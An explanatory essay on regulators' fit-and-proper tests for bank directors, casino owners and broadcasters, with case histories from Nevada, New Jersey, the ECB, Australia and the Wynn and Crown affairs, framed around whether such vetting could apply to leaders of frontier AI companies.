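# Fit-and-proper tests for bank directors, casino owners and broadcasters, and whether they could be applied to the leaders of AI companies

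## What is a fit-and-proper test?

A fit-and-proper test is a regulator's decision on whether a named person may hold a senior role or a large stake in a licensed business. Bank supervisors, casino commissions and broadcasting authorities all make such decisions. In US gaming law, the decision is called a suitability finding. The International Association of Deposit Insurers' *Fit and Proper* defines fitness as competence, and propriety as integrity and suitability. The usual reason for the test is that customers of a bank or casino cannot vet its owners themselves. The Bank for International Settlements' *Fit and Proper Principles*, written for supervisors of large financial groups, say that key shareholders should not be "a source of weakness" to the firms they own.

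"Fit and proper" has no precise meaning on its own, as the judges explained in the High Court of Australia's *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v. Bond and Others* (1990). Its meaning depends on the activity and the ends that activity serves, so someone fit to run a radio station may be unfit to run a bank. Nevada's casino regulators go further and tie each finding to one role, so a person who changes jobs within the same casino may have to be assessed again. Understanding a particular test therefore requires knowing whom it covers, what it assesses, when it applies and what happens to those who fail.

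### Whom, what, when, and what then

Fit-and-proper tests apply to executives and directors. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. According to its *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021), it assesses every member of a bank's board, including non-executives, who take no part in daily management. Draft guidelines from the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2026) would have supervisors of large institutions also assess the chief financial officer and the heads of internal control.

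Many regulators also review controllers, the people or bodies whose shares or votes give them significant influence over a licensed company. In one case before the General Court of the European Union, the European Central Bank had opposed the purchase of a bank because it believed the would-be buyers lacked good repute and financial soundness, among other failings. In Nevada, review can extend beyond controllers to a casino's lenders, whom the state's gaming commission may deem unsuitable under *NRS 463.170*.

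Regulators' criteria fall roughly into integrity, competence and money. The ECB uses five: experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and independence of mind, time commitment, and whether the board as a whole has the right mix of people. Nevada's commissioners look at character, honesty, criminal record, habits and associations, and for a casino licence they also consider business competence and the source of the financing. The ECB is more flexible about experience than about reputation. It will sometimes approve a director who knows too little about banking on the condition that they take a course. But it considers a person's reputation either good or bad, with no degrees in between, and applies the same standard of reputation to directors of small and large banks.

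The timing of the test varies. Under pre-approval, a person may not take up a role or stake until the regulator has agreed. Under notification, the company checks the person itself and then tells the regulator. The EU's banking directive long left that choice to national legislators, though the EBA's draft now provides for an application before appointment for new executives and board chairs. In the UK, *Part V Performance of Regulated Activities* (2018), part of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, requires pre-approval for senior bankers and gives the regulator three months to decide, not counting time spent waiting for information it has requested.

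Scrutiny usually continues after approval. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 463.1405* (2020) requires the state's gaming board to keep observing licensees and anyone else with a material involvement in a casino. In Europe, banks must immediately report any new fact that may affect a director's suitability, such as a criminal investigation, according to the ECB's *Fit and proper* (2026).

A fit-and-proper test that applies only when a particular event occurs, such as the acquisition of a stake in a bank, will miss people for whom that event never occurs. The ECB tried to oppose the stake that Silvio Berlusconi, the former Italian prime minister, held in Banca Mediolanum by treating a corporate reorganisation as a new acquisition. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2024) held that he had acquired nothing in 2016 and still owned a stake he had bought before the relevant EU rules took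 effect in Italy, so the ECB had no lawful power to object. The court did not decide whether he was a suitable owner.

Regulators can reject candidates who fail the test, but they also have milder options. UK regulators can approve a senior manager subject to conditions or for a limited time, and Nevada's commission can issue a probationary licence under section 463.220 of the Nevada Revised Statutes. The ECB's most common conditions, according to the law firm Chetcuti Cauchi Advocates, are training, a probationary period and giving up an outside directorship.

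The consequences are heavier for people already in post. The ECB can remove a board member at any time, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank updates guide to management*. The FSA (2010), then the UK's financial regulator, withdrew one manager's approval at a bridging-loan company and in the same notice barred her from similar roles at every other authorised firm. A regulator may also press an unsuitable owner to sell, or may revoke the company's licence.

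Some candidates never reach a decision. In the UK, an applicant may withdraw before the regulator decides, as long as the candidate and the prospective employer consent. A doubtful candidate can therefore leave without a refusal on the record. In Nevada, by contrast, anyone who files an application agrees under the Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 4, Applications* (2023) that the authorities may rule on it even if it becomes moot for any reason other than death.

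### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof is the duty to persuade the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker has to be. In a criminal trial, the prosecution bears the burden and the standard is very high. Many licensing laws put the burden on the applicant, and Nevada's does so explicitly. In the UK, the regulator may approve a candidate only if it is "satisfied" that he or she is fit and proper, which has much the same effect.

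Ms Hale, an invented applicant, ran a payments firm eight years ago. Two former colleagues say she told them to hide losses from the auditors, which she denies. The police investigated, found that the emails from that period no longer existed, and closed the case without bringing charges.

Prosecutors have not charged her with a crime. If they did, they would have two witnesses and no documents to set against her flat denial, and she would very probably be acquitted.

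Now suppose she wants to run a casino in Nevada. The commission must deny her application unless she satisfies it of her honesty and integrity, so two accusers may be enough for a denial even if the commission can't decide whether to believe them. She can invoke a constitutional privilege and decline to answer questions, but the commission can deny her application for that too. She pays for the investigation and waives any claim for damages if the publicity ruins her.

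At a large euro-area bank, Ms Hale would start from a better position, because the ECB presumes that an appointee is of good repute unless there are "objective and demonstrable grounds" to think otherwise. But it can refuse her over any material doubt about her ability to run a bank soundly. The proceedings did not get far, but the alleged conduct was very close to her new duties. The ECB would consider both facts, along with how open she had been about the case and how she had behaved since. It generally treats even an adverse finding as spent after five years if nobody went to prison, and there is no finding against her. On the same facts, then, she has no case to answer in court and a poor chance of approval in Nevada, but the ECB would more likely than not approve her.

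Nevada's justification is that a gaming licence is a privilege. Under its regulations, the licence is revocable and the holder acquires no vested right in it. The state has to justify taking a criminal defendant's liberty because she already has it, whereas a licence applicant is asking for something she does not yet have. This argument is persuasive for newcomers and less so for people already in place. Nevada applies the same standards to both, although removing a founder may deprive him of the company he built, while refusing Ms Hale denies her a prospect.

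Regulators also have to choose which mistakes to tolerate. Criminal courts let some guilty people go in order to convict very few innocent ones, whereas a regulator that makes applicants prove their fitness will turn away some honest people in order to let in fewer dishonest ones. That seems reasonable where a bad owner could do great damage and a rejected candidate can find other work. It is still hard on someone whose accusers are lying, because she can seldom prove, for example, that a conversation never took place.

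Pilatus Bank, in Malta, lost its licence partly because of criminal charges against its owner that were never proved. In 2018 US authorities arrested its sole shareholder on charges of breaching American sanctions against Iran. Depositors asked for more than 40% of the bank's deposits back, and it lost the correspondent bank it depended on for international payments. The ECB then withdrew its licence. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, but the General Court upheld the ECB's decision in *Pilatus Bank and Pilatus Holding v ECB* (2022). The court held that an indictment alone does not destroy a shareholder's good repute, but that an indictment together with specific evidence that the public has lost confidence in him can justify closing the bank, as A&O Shearman's *EU General Court holds that indictment of a controlling shareholder may justify* (2022) explains. Linklaters' *The long arm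 of sanctions indictments* reports that the presumption of innocence did not help the bank, because it does not rule out measures that are neither criminal sanctions nor accusations of crime. The Court of Justice decided a later appeal in 2024 on admissibility and the lawyer's authority to act, according to the Publications Office of the EU's *Case C-256/22 P* (2024).

The reasoning in Pilatus relies heavily on a risk particular to banks, which is that frightened depositors can empty one in days. In industries where customers cannot start a run, it is less obvious that public perception should count against someone no court has convicted.

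### The person and the company

A judgement on a person can become a judgement on a company, as when Pilatus lost its licence over its owner's reputation. Regulators' rules often treat the two separately. The FSA, for instance, had one set of criteria for individuals, described in *FIT The Fit and Proper test for Approved Persons*, and another for firms. In practice, though, a company acts through people, and sometimes mainly through one person.

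Alan Bond, an Australian businessman, controlled a group of companies with television and radio licences. The Premier of Queensland, Sir Joh Bjelke-Petersen, sued one of them for defamation, and Bond agreed to settle for $400,000. The Australian Broadcasting Tribunal looked into the payment and renewed the station's licence in 1987. In January 1988, Bond told a television interviewer that the Premier had made it clear that he expected the matter to be resolved if Bond was to keep doing business successfully in Queensland.

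The Tribunal reopened the case and found in 1989 that Bond had paid because he believed the Premier might otherwise harm his interests. It also found that Bond had deliberately misled the Tribunal in 1986 and had threatened to expose a business competitor on television. Bond and the Premier denied any impropriety between them, and the Tribunal made no finding against the Premier. Bond rejected the ruling and promised to use every available means to clear his name, according to NZPA-AAP's *ABT ruling to be contested by Bond*.

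Bond held no broadcasting licence himself, and Australian law allowed only companies to hold one. The Tribunal nevertheless concluded that he would fail the test if he applied, and that four licensed companies he controlled were therefore no longer fit. The Federal Court set those conclusions aside, but the High Court held that it was wrong to do so. A regulator can ordinarily judge a company by one person if that person regularly exercises control in all important matters, but when the person with the power leaves decisions to others, the regulator will ordinarily have to look at the managers too.

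Bond's side offered undertakings to insulate the companies from him, but the Tribunal refused them because it had little confidence that he would not "ultimately prevail" wherever his interests were at stake. The High Court saw no legal error in the refusal. The Court also allowed regulators to revisit an approval when new and material information about earlier conduct comes to light. Otherwise a licensee could protect itself by hiding the facts until it was approved.

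### Past acts and future conduct

In doubting the undertakings, the Tribunal was predicting what Bond would do next. Fit-and-proper decisions generally work this way. A regulator uses a person's past conduct as evidence of what they will do with a bank or a television station, whereas a criminal court establishes what they did. The ECB calls its assessment "prudential and preventive", and the High Court said character matters because it indicates likely future conduct.

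Predicting people's conduct from their past assumes that character is stable. The Professional Standards Councils' *'Fit and Proper Person' Test* (2021), an Australian paper on entry to the professions, defines character as a person's "stable personality traits", including personal values. If people are that stable, a record of deceit is a good reason to refuse somebody, but if conduct depends more on pressure and opportunity, a clean record is weak evidence of how a person will behave in a far more powerful job. The ECB makes some allowance for change by considering whether an appointee can say what they might have done to prevent past wrongdoing and what they learned from it, though a well-advised appointee can prepare those answers.

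### Other ways of holding leaders to account

Criminal prosecution punishes a proven offence, usually after the damage is done. Director disqualification bars a person from running companies in general, but it too normally follows misconduct, and it doesn't vet people before they join a board. A security clearance is more like a fit-and-proper test because a government can refuse one on doubt alone, but a refusal only blocks access to secrets and doesn't reduce the person's power over the company. A board can dismiss a chief executive faster than any regulator could, and on much less evidence, unless the chief executive controls the board. Fit-and-proper reviews also take these checks into account. The ECB, for example, treats a pending prosecution, a disqualification or a dismissal as relevant to a candidate's reputation.

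Fit-and-proper tests could in principle cover the few executives, directors and owners who run frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. No regulator has to find these people fit before they take charge. Could tests like those for bank directors, casino owners and broadcasters be applied to them in practice, and would they keep out people who are unfit?

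## How do casino regulators investigate an owner?

Nevada's casino licensing is among the most intrusive fit-and-proper reviews anywhere, and the state adopted it after organised criminals had bought into the industry. When Nevada legalised casinos in 1931, it left licensing to the counties, which collected fees but did not check backgrounds. Banks would not lend to casinos, so much of the money and know-how came from people who had run illegal gambling in other states. Benjamin "Bugsy" Siegel, a reputed mobster, opened the Flamingo in Las Vegas in 1946 and met little local resistance. Criminals profited by skimming, or removing cash before the casino recorded it. *Practical Perspectives on Gambling Regulatory Processes for Study by Japan* (Roberts, Abarbanel and Bernhard, 2017) puts the skim at one casino at up to $7 million a year.

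Senator Estes Kefauver brought his committee on organised crime to Las Vegas in 1950. His report criticised the casinos for their criminal ties and the state for letting casino executives sit on public boards, according to *Becky Harris Part 1* (2018), from the Nevada public radio station KNPR. One of those boards was the Nevada Tax Commission, which had regulated casinos since 1945. Kefauver and his allies also wanted a 10% federal tax on wagers, which would have crippled the industry.

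Nevada tightened its rules slowly. A 1953 law barred anyone with a felony conviction in the past five years, but convictions for illegal gambling did not count. In 1955 the legislature created the Gaming Control Board, whose first three members included a former FBI man and an accountant (KNPR, 2018). In 1959 it added the Gaming Commission, whose five part-time members make the final decision on the Board's recommendations. In 1960 the regulators drew up a list of 11 people whom casinos had to keep out, known as the Black Book. Fear of the federal government drove much of this. In 1961 Governor Grant Sawyer travelled to Washington to stop a planned federal raid on every major casino in Reno and Las Vegas.

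Until 1969 every shareholder in a Nevada casino needed a licence, which in practice ruled out public companies. By then the billionaire Howard Hughes had begun buying casinos, some of them from criminal groups, and putting business-school graduates in charge. In 1969 the legislature allowed corporations to hold licences without requiring one for every shareholder.

New Jersey's voters approved casinos for Atlantic City in 1976, and the Casino Control Act followed in 1977. The state split the work between the Division of Gaming Enforcement, which investigates, and the Casino Control Commission, which decides. The first casino, Resorts International, was going to be ready to open long before the investigators finished, so the legislature let the Commission issue temporary permits. Resorts opened in May 1978 and had its full licence hearing months later, according to the Commission's *A Brief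 History of the Casino Control Commission*. In 1980 one of the commissioners resigned over Abscam, a federal bribery investigation, and the legislature replaced the part-time Commission with a full-time one.

### From the application to the decision

A Nevada investigation begins with a 68-page personal history form, which owners, directors and key executives fill in. It covers their schooling, past addresses, business interests, finances and gifts they have received. They also give fingerprints, sign releases that open their records to investigating agents, and swear that they have disclosed everything. The State of New Jersey's *Article 6. Licensing* requires applicants to disclose information covering at least the past ten years, including their family, habits and personal associates. Applicants must also request a letter from the police in the places where they live and work, setting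 out any relevant information the police hold on them.

Nevada's agents then interview the applicant in private, on tape, going through the form line by line. Applicants bring their passports so the agents can see where they have travelled.

The agents review five years, and sometimes ten or more, of tax returns and statements from every bank and investment account. If the applicant has bought a house or a car, they ask for the financing documents. They can then compare what the applicant has spent with what he has earned and declared, and look for money that came from somebody else.

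The agents also go through the applicant's police and court records, talk to references and former employers, and may visit the applicant at the office or at home. State law allows them to inspect business premises and read emails and phone logs. A slow or grudging answer can itself delay a licence.

Applicants pay for the investigation, including the agents' foreign travel. In New Jersey, licence fees financed both regulators entirely. The New Jersey Casino Control Commission's *Annual Report* (1985) gives a budget of $19.4 million and 462 full-time employees for the Commission alone, when Atlantic City had eleven casinos. Those employees also licensed some 40,000 casino workers, so only part of the money went on vetting owners.

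At the end of an investigation, Nevada's agents put any unresolved questions to the applicant or the applicant's lawyer and write a confidential report. The Board and the Commission read it, but the applicant is not allowed to. Each body then considers the application at a public meeting, where members can raise even private matters from the report. The Board makes a recommendation, and the Commission can refuse a licence "for any cause deemed reasonable". Roberts and colleagues state that a rejected applicant cannot appeal to the courts and cannot work for, advise or supply any other licensed casino in Nevada. New Jersey's system is fairer, since it is hard for Nevada applicants to answer a report they haven't seen. New Jersey's Commission must decide within 90 days of the end of its hearing and, if a rejected applicant asks, set out the specific facts it found.

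Nevada makes one large exception to pre-approval. Companies need a licence before they can open, but a new executive at a licensed casino can start work while their application is under review. An investigation takes several months, so someone the regulators later reject could have been running the casino all that time.

Regulators can also approve a company on condition that it cuts ties with a particular person. New Jersey's Commission found that Caesars' Atlantic City company would have qualified for a licence if not for the brothers Stuart and Clifford Perlman, who had extensive interests in it, according to the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division. In 1982 it found Hugh Hefner, the founder and chairman of Playboy, unqualified. *Past AC license denials* (Schwartz, 2007) reports that the commissioners believed he had lied on the witness stand. Playboy had to remove him or give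 up its casino. Hefner appealed and lost, and the company sold its interest in the casino in 1984.

### Whom the rules cover, and what they must prove

New Jersey, like Nevada, puts the burden of proof on the applicant. Nevada's commissioners have to be "satisfied" of an applicant's honesty, whereas New Jersey requires "clear and convincing evidence" of good character, honesty and integrity. That standard is lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt but higher than the ordinary civil standard, under which a claim need only be more likely true than false, so an applicant who is probably honest can still fail.

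Nevada has no automatic disqualifiers, so its regulators weigh a conviction by its seriousness and age. New Jersey's Commission must reject anyone convicted of a listed crime, such as theft, bribery or perjury, although applicants can try to show that a conviction more than ten years old should not count. It must also reject anyone who committed such a crime, even if the prosecution ended without a conviction. Another ground for rejection is associating with career criminals, if the association creates "a reasonable belief" that it would harm gaming. This is a lower standard than the strong proof of good character that New Jersey requires from applicants.

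An owner's exposure to the New Jersey test depends on how the person or fund has invested:

| Interest | Who must qualify |
|---|---|
| Shares in the company that holds the casino licence | Every holder, whatever the size of the stake |
| Shares in a parent company | Holders of 5% or more, unless the Division's director waives the test |
| Shares in a parent company held by an institutional investor | Exempt below 25%, if the investment is passive |
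| Debt connected to the casino | Holders of 25% or more, or 10% if the borrower has defaulted |
| Bank loans in the ordinary course of business | Nobody |

Anyone who can control a licensed company or elect most of its board must qualify, whatever percentage they own. The Nevada Revised Statutes still apply the state's old rule to most limited partnerships, requiring everyone with any kind of interest in one to qualify individually.

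The institutional waiver lets pension funds and asset managers buy casino shares without being investigated individually. A fund must certify that it bought the shares only as an investment and does not intend to influence the company, though it can still vote. If it later decides to seek influence, it must give 30 days' notice and apply to qualify before it acts. The director can also insist on a review if a fund's holding gives it substantial influence. The waiver is a sensible concession to the way public companies raise money, but a shareholder with 24% of the votes can have a great deal of influence, and at the outset the regulator relies mostly on the fund's own statement of its intentions.

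New Jersey also allows an unsuitable shareholder to be removed after the purchase. A public company that holds a casino licence must state in its charter that anyone who fails the test has to sell their shares. If the Commission disapproves a transfer of shares in a private company, the company must have the right to buy them back at the lower of the market price and what the holder paid.

### The Stardust

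Criminals can control a business through an owner with a clean record. In the 1970s Argent Corporation ran four Las Vegas casinos, including the Stardust. Its chairman, Allen Glick, had a clean record and a Nevada licence, yet organised crime secretly controlled the Stardust. Investigators who search an applicant's own history for convictions, unexplained money and disreputable associates can miss people who control the business without holding shares or signing documents, whether or not the owner knows he is serving them.

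Nevada's regulators did stop one man close to Argent, Frank "Lefty" Rosenthal, from getting a licence. Rosenthal, a consultant to Argent's chairman, had been a professional gambler and illegal bookmaker. He had been arrested several times for gambling, and Florida had barred him from its racetracks. He was also alleged to have bribed college athletes to fix games, and suspected of ties to organised crime. The Commission held a two-day hearing on whether he had significant influence over Argent, then ordered him to apply for a licence.

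At the licensing hearing, the Board told Rosenthal that it was up to him to explain his past. It found his evidence inadequate, and the Commission unanimously turned him down because licensing him would tend to discredit the state. The commissioners could refuse him on that ground without deciding whether he had bribed anyone.

Rosenthal sued. A lower court annulled the decision, but the Nevada Supreme Court reinstated it in 1977, holding that a gaming licence is a privilege and that regulators may rely on hearsay. He then worked at the Stardust as food and beverage director and later as entertainment director, believing neither job required a licence. The Commission ordered him to reapply and refused him again. He also lost a federal civil-rights case, and his name stayed in the Black Book until after his death in 2008.

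None of this ended the skimming. In 1982 the Board began looking into FBI reports that the Stardust's casino manager and his assistant were involved in it. Its undercover investigators found that staff were writing false fill slips, which record chips or cash sent to the gaming tables, for money that never got there. By December 1983 the Board had suspended the Stardust's licences. Boyd Gaming, a family business the Board had approached, took over the gambling under an emergency court order. The owners kept the rest of the hotel for 16 months before selling the whole property to Boyd.

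Suspending the licences worked, but it came late. According to Roberts and colleagues, the regulators had learned of skimming at Argent's casinos when Rosenthal first applied for a licence, more than six years before they suspended the Stardust's licence.

### Judging people by their associates

If a clean record proves so little, regulators have good reason to look at the people around an applicant. But they then risk penalising one person for another's reputation, and New Jersey has done so in ways that are still disputable.

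Hilton Hotels already ran three hotel-casinos in Nevada when it started building in Atlantic City before it had a New Jersey licence. In 1984 the Commission questioned its chairman, Barron Hilton, at length about Sidney Korshak, a labour lawyer. Hilton had kept Korshak on a retainer of $50,000 a year for 13 years, despite national publicity about his reputation among law-enforcement agencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Barron Hilton Weathers Casino, Takeover Battles*. Schwartz calls the concern "a possible link to organized crime".

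The Commission refused the licence on 28 February 1985. In its annual report, it explained that Hilton had not satisfactorily answered some questions about alleged improprieties in another state, and that the Commission still had doubts about some of the company's gaming executives. The explanation included no finding that Hilton had dealt with organised crime.

A month later the Commission voted 3–1 to rehear the case and take more evidence about Korshak, as the Los Angeles Times' *Hilton Wins Reprieve on N.J. Casino License* (1985) reported. The rehearing never happened, because Hilton sold the nearly finished casino to Donald Trump for $320 million. Hilton returned to Atlantic City within about a decade by buying Bally Entertainment.

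Resorts International, whose licence came up for renewal at the same time, also faced allegations of misconduct, in its case in the Bahamas. The Commission voted 3–1 to renew the licence against the Division's advice, and the Division challenged the renewal in court. Hilton may have been easier to refuse because, unlike Resorts, it was not already running a casino, although the Commission maintained that it had demanded every piece of evidence from both companies.

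The Commission held the state to a stricter standard that year, refusing to put two alleged members of organised crime on its list of excluded gamblers because newspaper clippings were not enough evidence. The burden of proof largely explains the contrast with Hilton, since the state had to prove its case against a gambler, whereas a casino applicant had to prove its own suitability.

Two decades later, MGM Mirage, which owned half of the Borgata casino in Atlantic City, formed an equal partnership in Macau with Pansy Ho, a Hong Kong businesswoman. Her father, Stanley Ho, had held Macau's casino monopoly. Some regulators and police forces had linked him to Chinese organised crime. Nevada and New Jersey both looked at the partnership. New Jersey could do so because it can review its licensees' ventures anywhere in the world.

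Nevada's Commission cleared her in March 2007 after she gave evidence in person, according to the trade publication GGRAsia. New Jersey's investigators spent nearly four years on the case and in May 2009 recommended that their Commission find her an unsuitable partner, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported. They concluded that Stanley Ho had let organised crime "operate and thrive" in his casinos, and that his daughter had not shown she was independent of him. They traced 90% of her money for the venture to her father, according to a column in Hotel Online (2010).

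MGM's chief executive, Jim Murren, replied that the investigators had acknowledged there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Pansy Ho. He added that other states' regulators had seen the same information and either approved the relationship or taken no action. The Hos did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *New Jersey OKs settlement over MGM Mirage's Borgata* (2010).

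Murren's reply concerned her conduct, but New Jersey's investigators were worried about her dependence on her father. She could have been entirely honest and still open to his influence. The Stardust is a good reason to take that worry seriously, and the source of her money was better evidence for it than his reputation alone. Even so, the test is hard for a daughter to pass, because good behaviour could not change who had financed her. The investigators did not accuse her of letting him run the business.

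MGM kept Pansy Ho as its partner and agreed, in a 2010 settlement, to sell its half of the Borgata casino in New Jersey within 30 months. It admitted no wrongdoing. The Commission approved the settlement, so it never ruled on the investigators' conclusion that Ho was unsuitable. In 2011 the New Jersey Division of Gaming Enforcement agreed to extend the deadline for the sale but stood by its findings, including its criticism of how MGM vetted its partners.

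### Did licensing drive out organised crime?

The National Gambling Impact Study Commission, a federal body, concluded in 1999 that organised crime no longer directly owned or ran casinos. It credited effective state regulation "coupled with the takeover of much of the industry by public corporations". Roberts and colleagues quote that conclusion in a history they wrote for the US Japan Business Council while Japan was preparing to license casinos. They present Nevada's system as a model, which is a stronger claim than the events they describe support.

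Licensing was not enough to keep criminals out of Nevada's casinos. Staff at the Stardust were still skimming in the early 1980s, more than 25 years after the state created the Gaming Control Board. By the mid-1980s, federal prosecutors had used RICO, a 1970 law against racketeering, to help convict several organised-crime figures of skimming from Las Vegas casinos. Such people did not have to apply for a licence, so a suitability review might never have reached them.

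Casinos had turned to criminals for money when banks would not lend. Corporate ownership removed much of the reason to do so, because a public company could borrow or sell shares instead. Nevada's legislators brought about corporate ownership partly by relaxing the licensing rules, since public companies could own casinos only once the state stopped vetting every shareholder.

Even so, licensing kept Rosenthal from lawfully holding a senior job, and it gave Nevada a way to take the Stardust's gambling away from its operators without waiting for criminal trials to finish. It also made casinos more respectable to lenders. Thomas Auriemma, a former director of New Jersey's Division of Gaming Enforcement, credits strict licensing with winning Wall Street's confidence.

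Auriemma also claims that organised crime has never had a part in owning, managing or operating a New Jersey casino. If he is right, that is a much better record than Nevada's, and New Jersey had strict licensing from the start. But he is defending the system he ran, and New Jersey's first casino opened in 1978, when public companies could already own casinos and prosecutors already had RICO, so its record cannot show how much of the difference was due to licensing.

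## What happens when a casino's founder is found wanting?

Steve Wynn built several of the best-known resorts in Las Vegas, including the Mirage and the Bellagio. In about 2005, Nevada found him suitable as chairman, chief executive and controlling shareholder of Wynn Resorts. In January 2018 the Wall Street Journal reported employees' allegations of sexual misconduct by Wynn over many years. One was from a manicurist who said in 2005 that he had raped her in his office, and who later received a $7.5 million settlement. Fortune (2019) reported that Wynn denied any non-consensual sex. He resigned on 6 February 2018 without severance, and in March he sold his entire stake for $2.1 billion, well below its value before the allegations.

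He left the company before any regulator had ruled on his conduct. Regulators still had to decide what to do about him, the executives who had kept quiet, and the company, which had depended on him. That took more than five years, and they never ruled on whether the allegations of assault were true.

### Was Wynn still the regulator's business?

In April 2018, Wynn Resorts was still building a casino in Everett, near Boston, under a Massachusetts license. That month the state's Gaming Commission held a hearing on whether Steve Wynn was still a "qualifier," the state's term for anyone who must pass its fit-and-proper test because of a connection to a licensed company.

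Wynn had sold all of his roughly 12% stake, but he could still vote at the May shareholders' meeting because he had held the shares in March. The Commission therefore agreed to drop him as a qualifier only once it had written proof that he had not voted, according to the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *MGC issues written decision regarding Stephen A. Wynn’s Status* (2018). The company also had to tell the Commission about any contact between him and its officers or directors. These were sensible precautions against a founder running the company from outside. But once Wynn was no longer a qualifier, Massachusetts did not have to decide whether he was suitable, and it turned to the company.

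### Nevada fines the company

In January 2019 Nevada's Gaming Control Board filed a complaint against Wynn Resorts, but not against Wynn himself, alleging that over 11 years executives had failed to investigate accusations of sexual misconduct and harassment. The Nevada Independent reported that the company settled and admitted most of the allegations, except a few lines about what particular top executives had known. The settlement left the amount of the fine open, but in it the state agreed not to seek to revoke or limit the licence.

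The Nevada Gaming Commission set the fine at $20 million in February. Its largest fine until then was $5.5 million, according to PBS. The Commission's chairman, Tony Alamo, wanted a fine large enough to warn every other licensee but did not want it to damage the company irreparably, Bloomberg Law reported.

### Massachusetts asks who knew

The Massachusetts Commission's investigators published a 209-page report in April 2019. They found that a small group of executives and employees, including some in the legal department, had known of allegations against Wynn and had disregarded company policy in handling them. Some executives had worked with outside lawyers to conceal allegations. WBUR's *Wynn Resorts Concealed Alleged Sexual Misconduct By Steve Wynn, Investigation Finds* (2019) explains that the investigators did not try to establish whether the allegations were true. Wynn Resorts did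 not contest the facts in the report and said that every employee who had known of a sexual assault allegation and failed to investigate or report it had left the company.

The commissioners then had to decide whether the company, without its founder, was fit to hold a licence. In their order of 30 April, they found numerous violations of state law and regulations, mostly failures to investigate allegations and to notify the Commission. They blamed a "founder-led" culture in which the chief executive got special treatment, which put the most vulnerable at grave risk. They still let the company keep its licence, but fined it $35 million and imposed conditions, according to the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *MGC Issues Decision and Order Regarding Suitability of Wynn Resorts* (2019).

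The commissioners explained that they lacked "substantial evidence to disrupt the licensee's suitability status". That wording suggests that they presumed the company suitable, whereas in 2013, as an applicant, it had to prove its suitability. Wynn Resorts, however, said that the Commission had found it suitable "by clear and convincing evidence". On either account, it helped the company a great deal that nearly everyone involved in the scandal and most of the old board had left.

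Matt Maddox, who had succeeded Wynn as chief executive, was the difficult case. He had learned that spa employees were complaining about Wynn's behaviour during massages, but did not confront him or investigate. He had also accepted an innocent explanation for a $700,000 settlement with a former employee. The commissioners criticised him for considering another post in the company for a senior lawyer whose role in the failures troubled them. Some of them thought this put loyalty above integrity. The lawyer left with nearly $10 million and refused to testify despite a subpoena.

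The Commission fined Maddox $500,000 and required the company to hire him an executive coach. CommonWealth Beacon reported that the commissioners disagreed over whether he was suitable, but a majority decided that his failings were mostly of competence and that he met the standards of honesty, integrity and good character. Wynn Resorts (2019) did not appeal, but it disputed the finding that he had broken company policy, pointing out that neither the Commission's investigators nor a special committee of the company's board had found any violation by him.

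The majority's distinction between competence and character is hard to apply to a subordinate of a powerful founder. An executive who doesn't follow up a complaint about his boss may be bad at managing people or may prefer not to find out, and the regulator sees the same inaction either way. Coaching might help with the first problem but is unlikely to help much with the second.

The other conditions applied to the company. It had to keep the roles of chair and chief executive separate for at least the 15-year term of the licence, and its board had to report directors' attendance at meetings. An independent monitor, chosen by the Commission and paid by the company, would review and report on whether the new policies were adequate and whether staff followed them, but would not run the casino.

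WGBH (2019) calculated that the fines came to less than two days of the company's 2018 revenue. $35 million alone seems unlikely to deter a company of that size. The publicity, the founder's forced absence and the loss of most of the old leadership probably harmed the company more.

### Can a regulator judge someone who has left?

In October 2019 Nevada's Board filed a separate complaint against Wynn personally. Four of its five counts concerned alleged sexual misconduct, and the fifth concerned his failure to testify at an investigative hearing. The Board asked the Commission to fine him and revoke his suitability finding.

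Wynn replied that the regulators had no jurisdiction over him, because he had resigned, sold his shares and left the industry before they filed the complaint. His lawyers argued that the relevant statutes were written in the present tense and did not apply to people who had left. The Board based its claim of jurisdiction partly on its duty to keep observing people it had found suitable.

The Commission refused to dismiss the case, so Wynn went to court. A district judge agreed with him, and noted that the Commission had conceded it had never pursued anyone who, before the complaint, had left the industry completely and did not intend to return. The Nevada Supreme Court reversed her decision in *Nevada Gaming Commission v. Wynn* (2022) because state law lets courts review the Commission's disciplinary decisions only once they are final, and refusing to dismiss a complaint is not a final decision.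 The justices did not decide whether the regulators had jurisdiction over Wynn.

Back before the Commission, Wynn denied the allegations in general terms. In the *Answer* that Campbell & Williams filed for him, he admitted using his own money to resolve disputes with two female employees, but argued that his suitability findings had ended when he resigned. He also denied refusing to take part in the investigation. His lawyers had offered written answers because former employees were suing him, but the regulators had turned the offer down.

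The two sides settled in July 2023. Wynn agreed to pay $10 million and to stay out of Nevada's gaming industry permanently, though he may hold a passive stake of less than 5% in a licensed company. He admitted no wrongdoing. A state lawyer told the commissioners that the Board's investigation had found evidence of "sexual conduct" between Wynn and some subordinate employees, according to Fortune (2023). That is much weaker than a finding of assault, and the Commission held no disciplinary hearing at which anyone could test it. The commissioners approved the settlement in under ten minutes, according to The Nevada Independent's *Gaming regulators accept $10M fine on Steve Wynn to conclude ‘sordid affair’*, which also cited a Forbes estimate that Wynn was worth $3.2 billion.

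As part of the deal, Wynn agreed that the Commission kept exclusive jurisdiction over the case, Vixio reported. The deal settled his case without a ruling that would apply to the next founder who resigns. If regulators had to stop once somebody left, anyone could avoid an adverse finding by resigning in time, and regulators elsewhere would have no decision to consult if that person applied to them. There is still a reasonable argument for stopping, since the test exists to protect the public and someone who has left the casino business can no longer do harm through it. The uncertainty also benefited Wynn, who left with a ban he had agreed to but no finding that he was unsuitable.

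### An owner who stayed

Wynn sold all his shares when he left. James Packer, the dominant shareholder in the Australian casino company Crown Resorts, left its board in 2018 but kept more than a third of its shares. In 2021 Patricia Bergin, a former judge who led an inquiry for the New South Wales casino regulator, concluded that Crown was unsuitable to run its new Sydney casino. She found that money launderers had used Crown subsidiaries' bank accounts, and that Crown had dealt with gambling-tour promoters linked to organised crime.

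Bergin also found that Packer had continued to influence Crown after leaving its board. Crown's executives had an agreement to share confidential information with him, and she thought his influence had harmed the way the company was run. A regulator that checked only the list of directors would have missed this influence.

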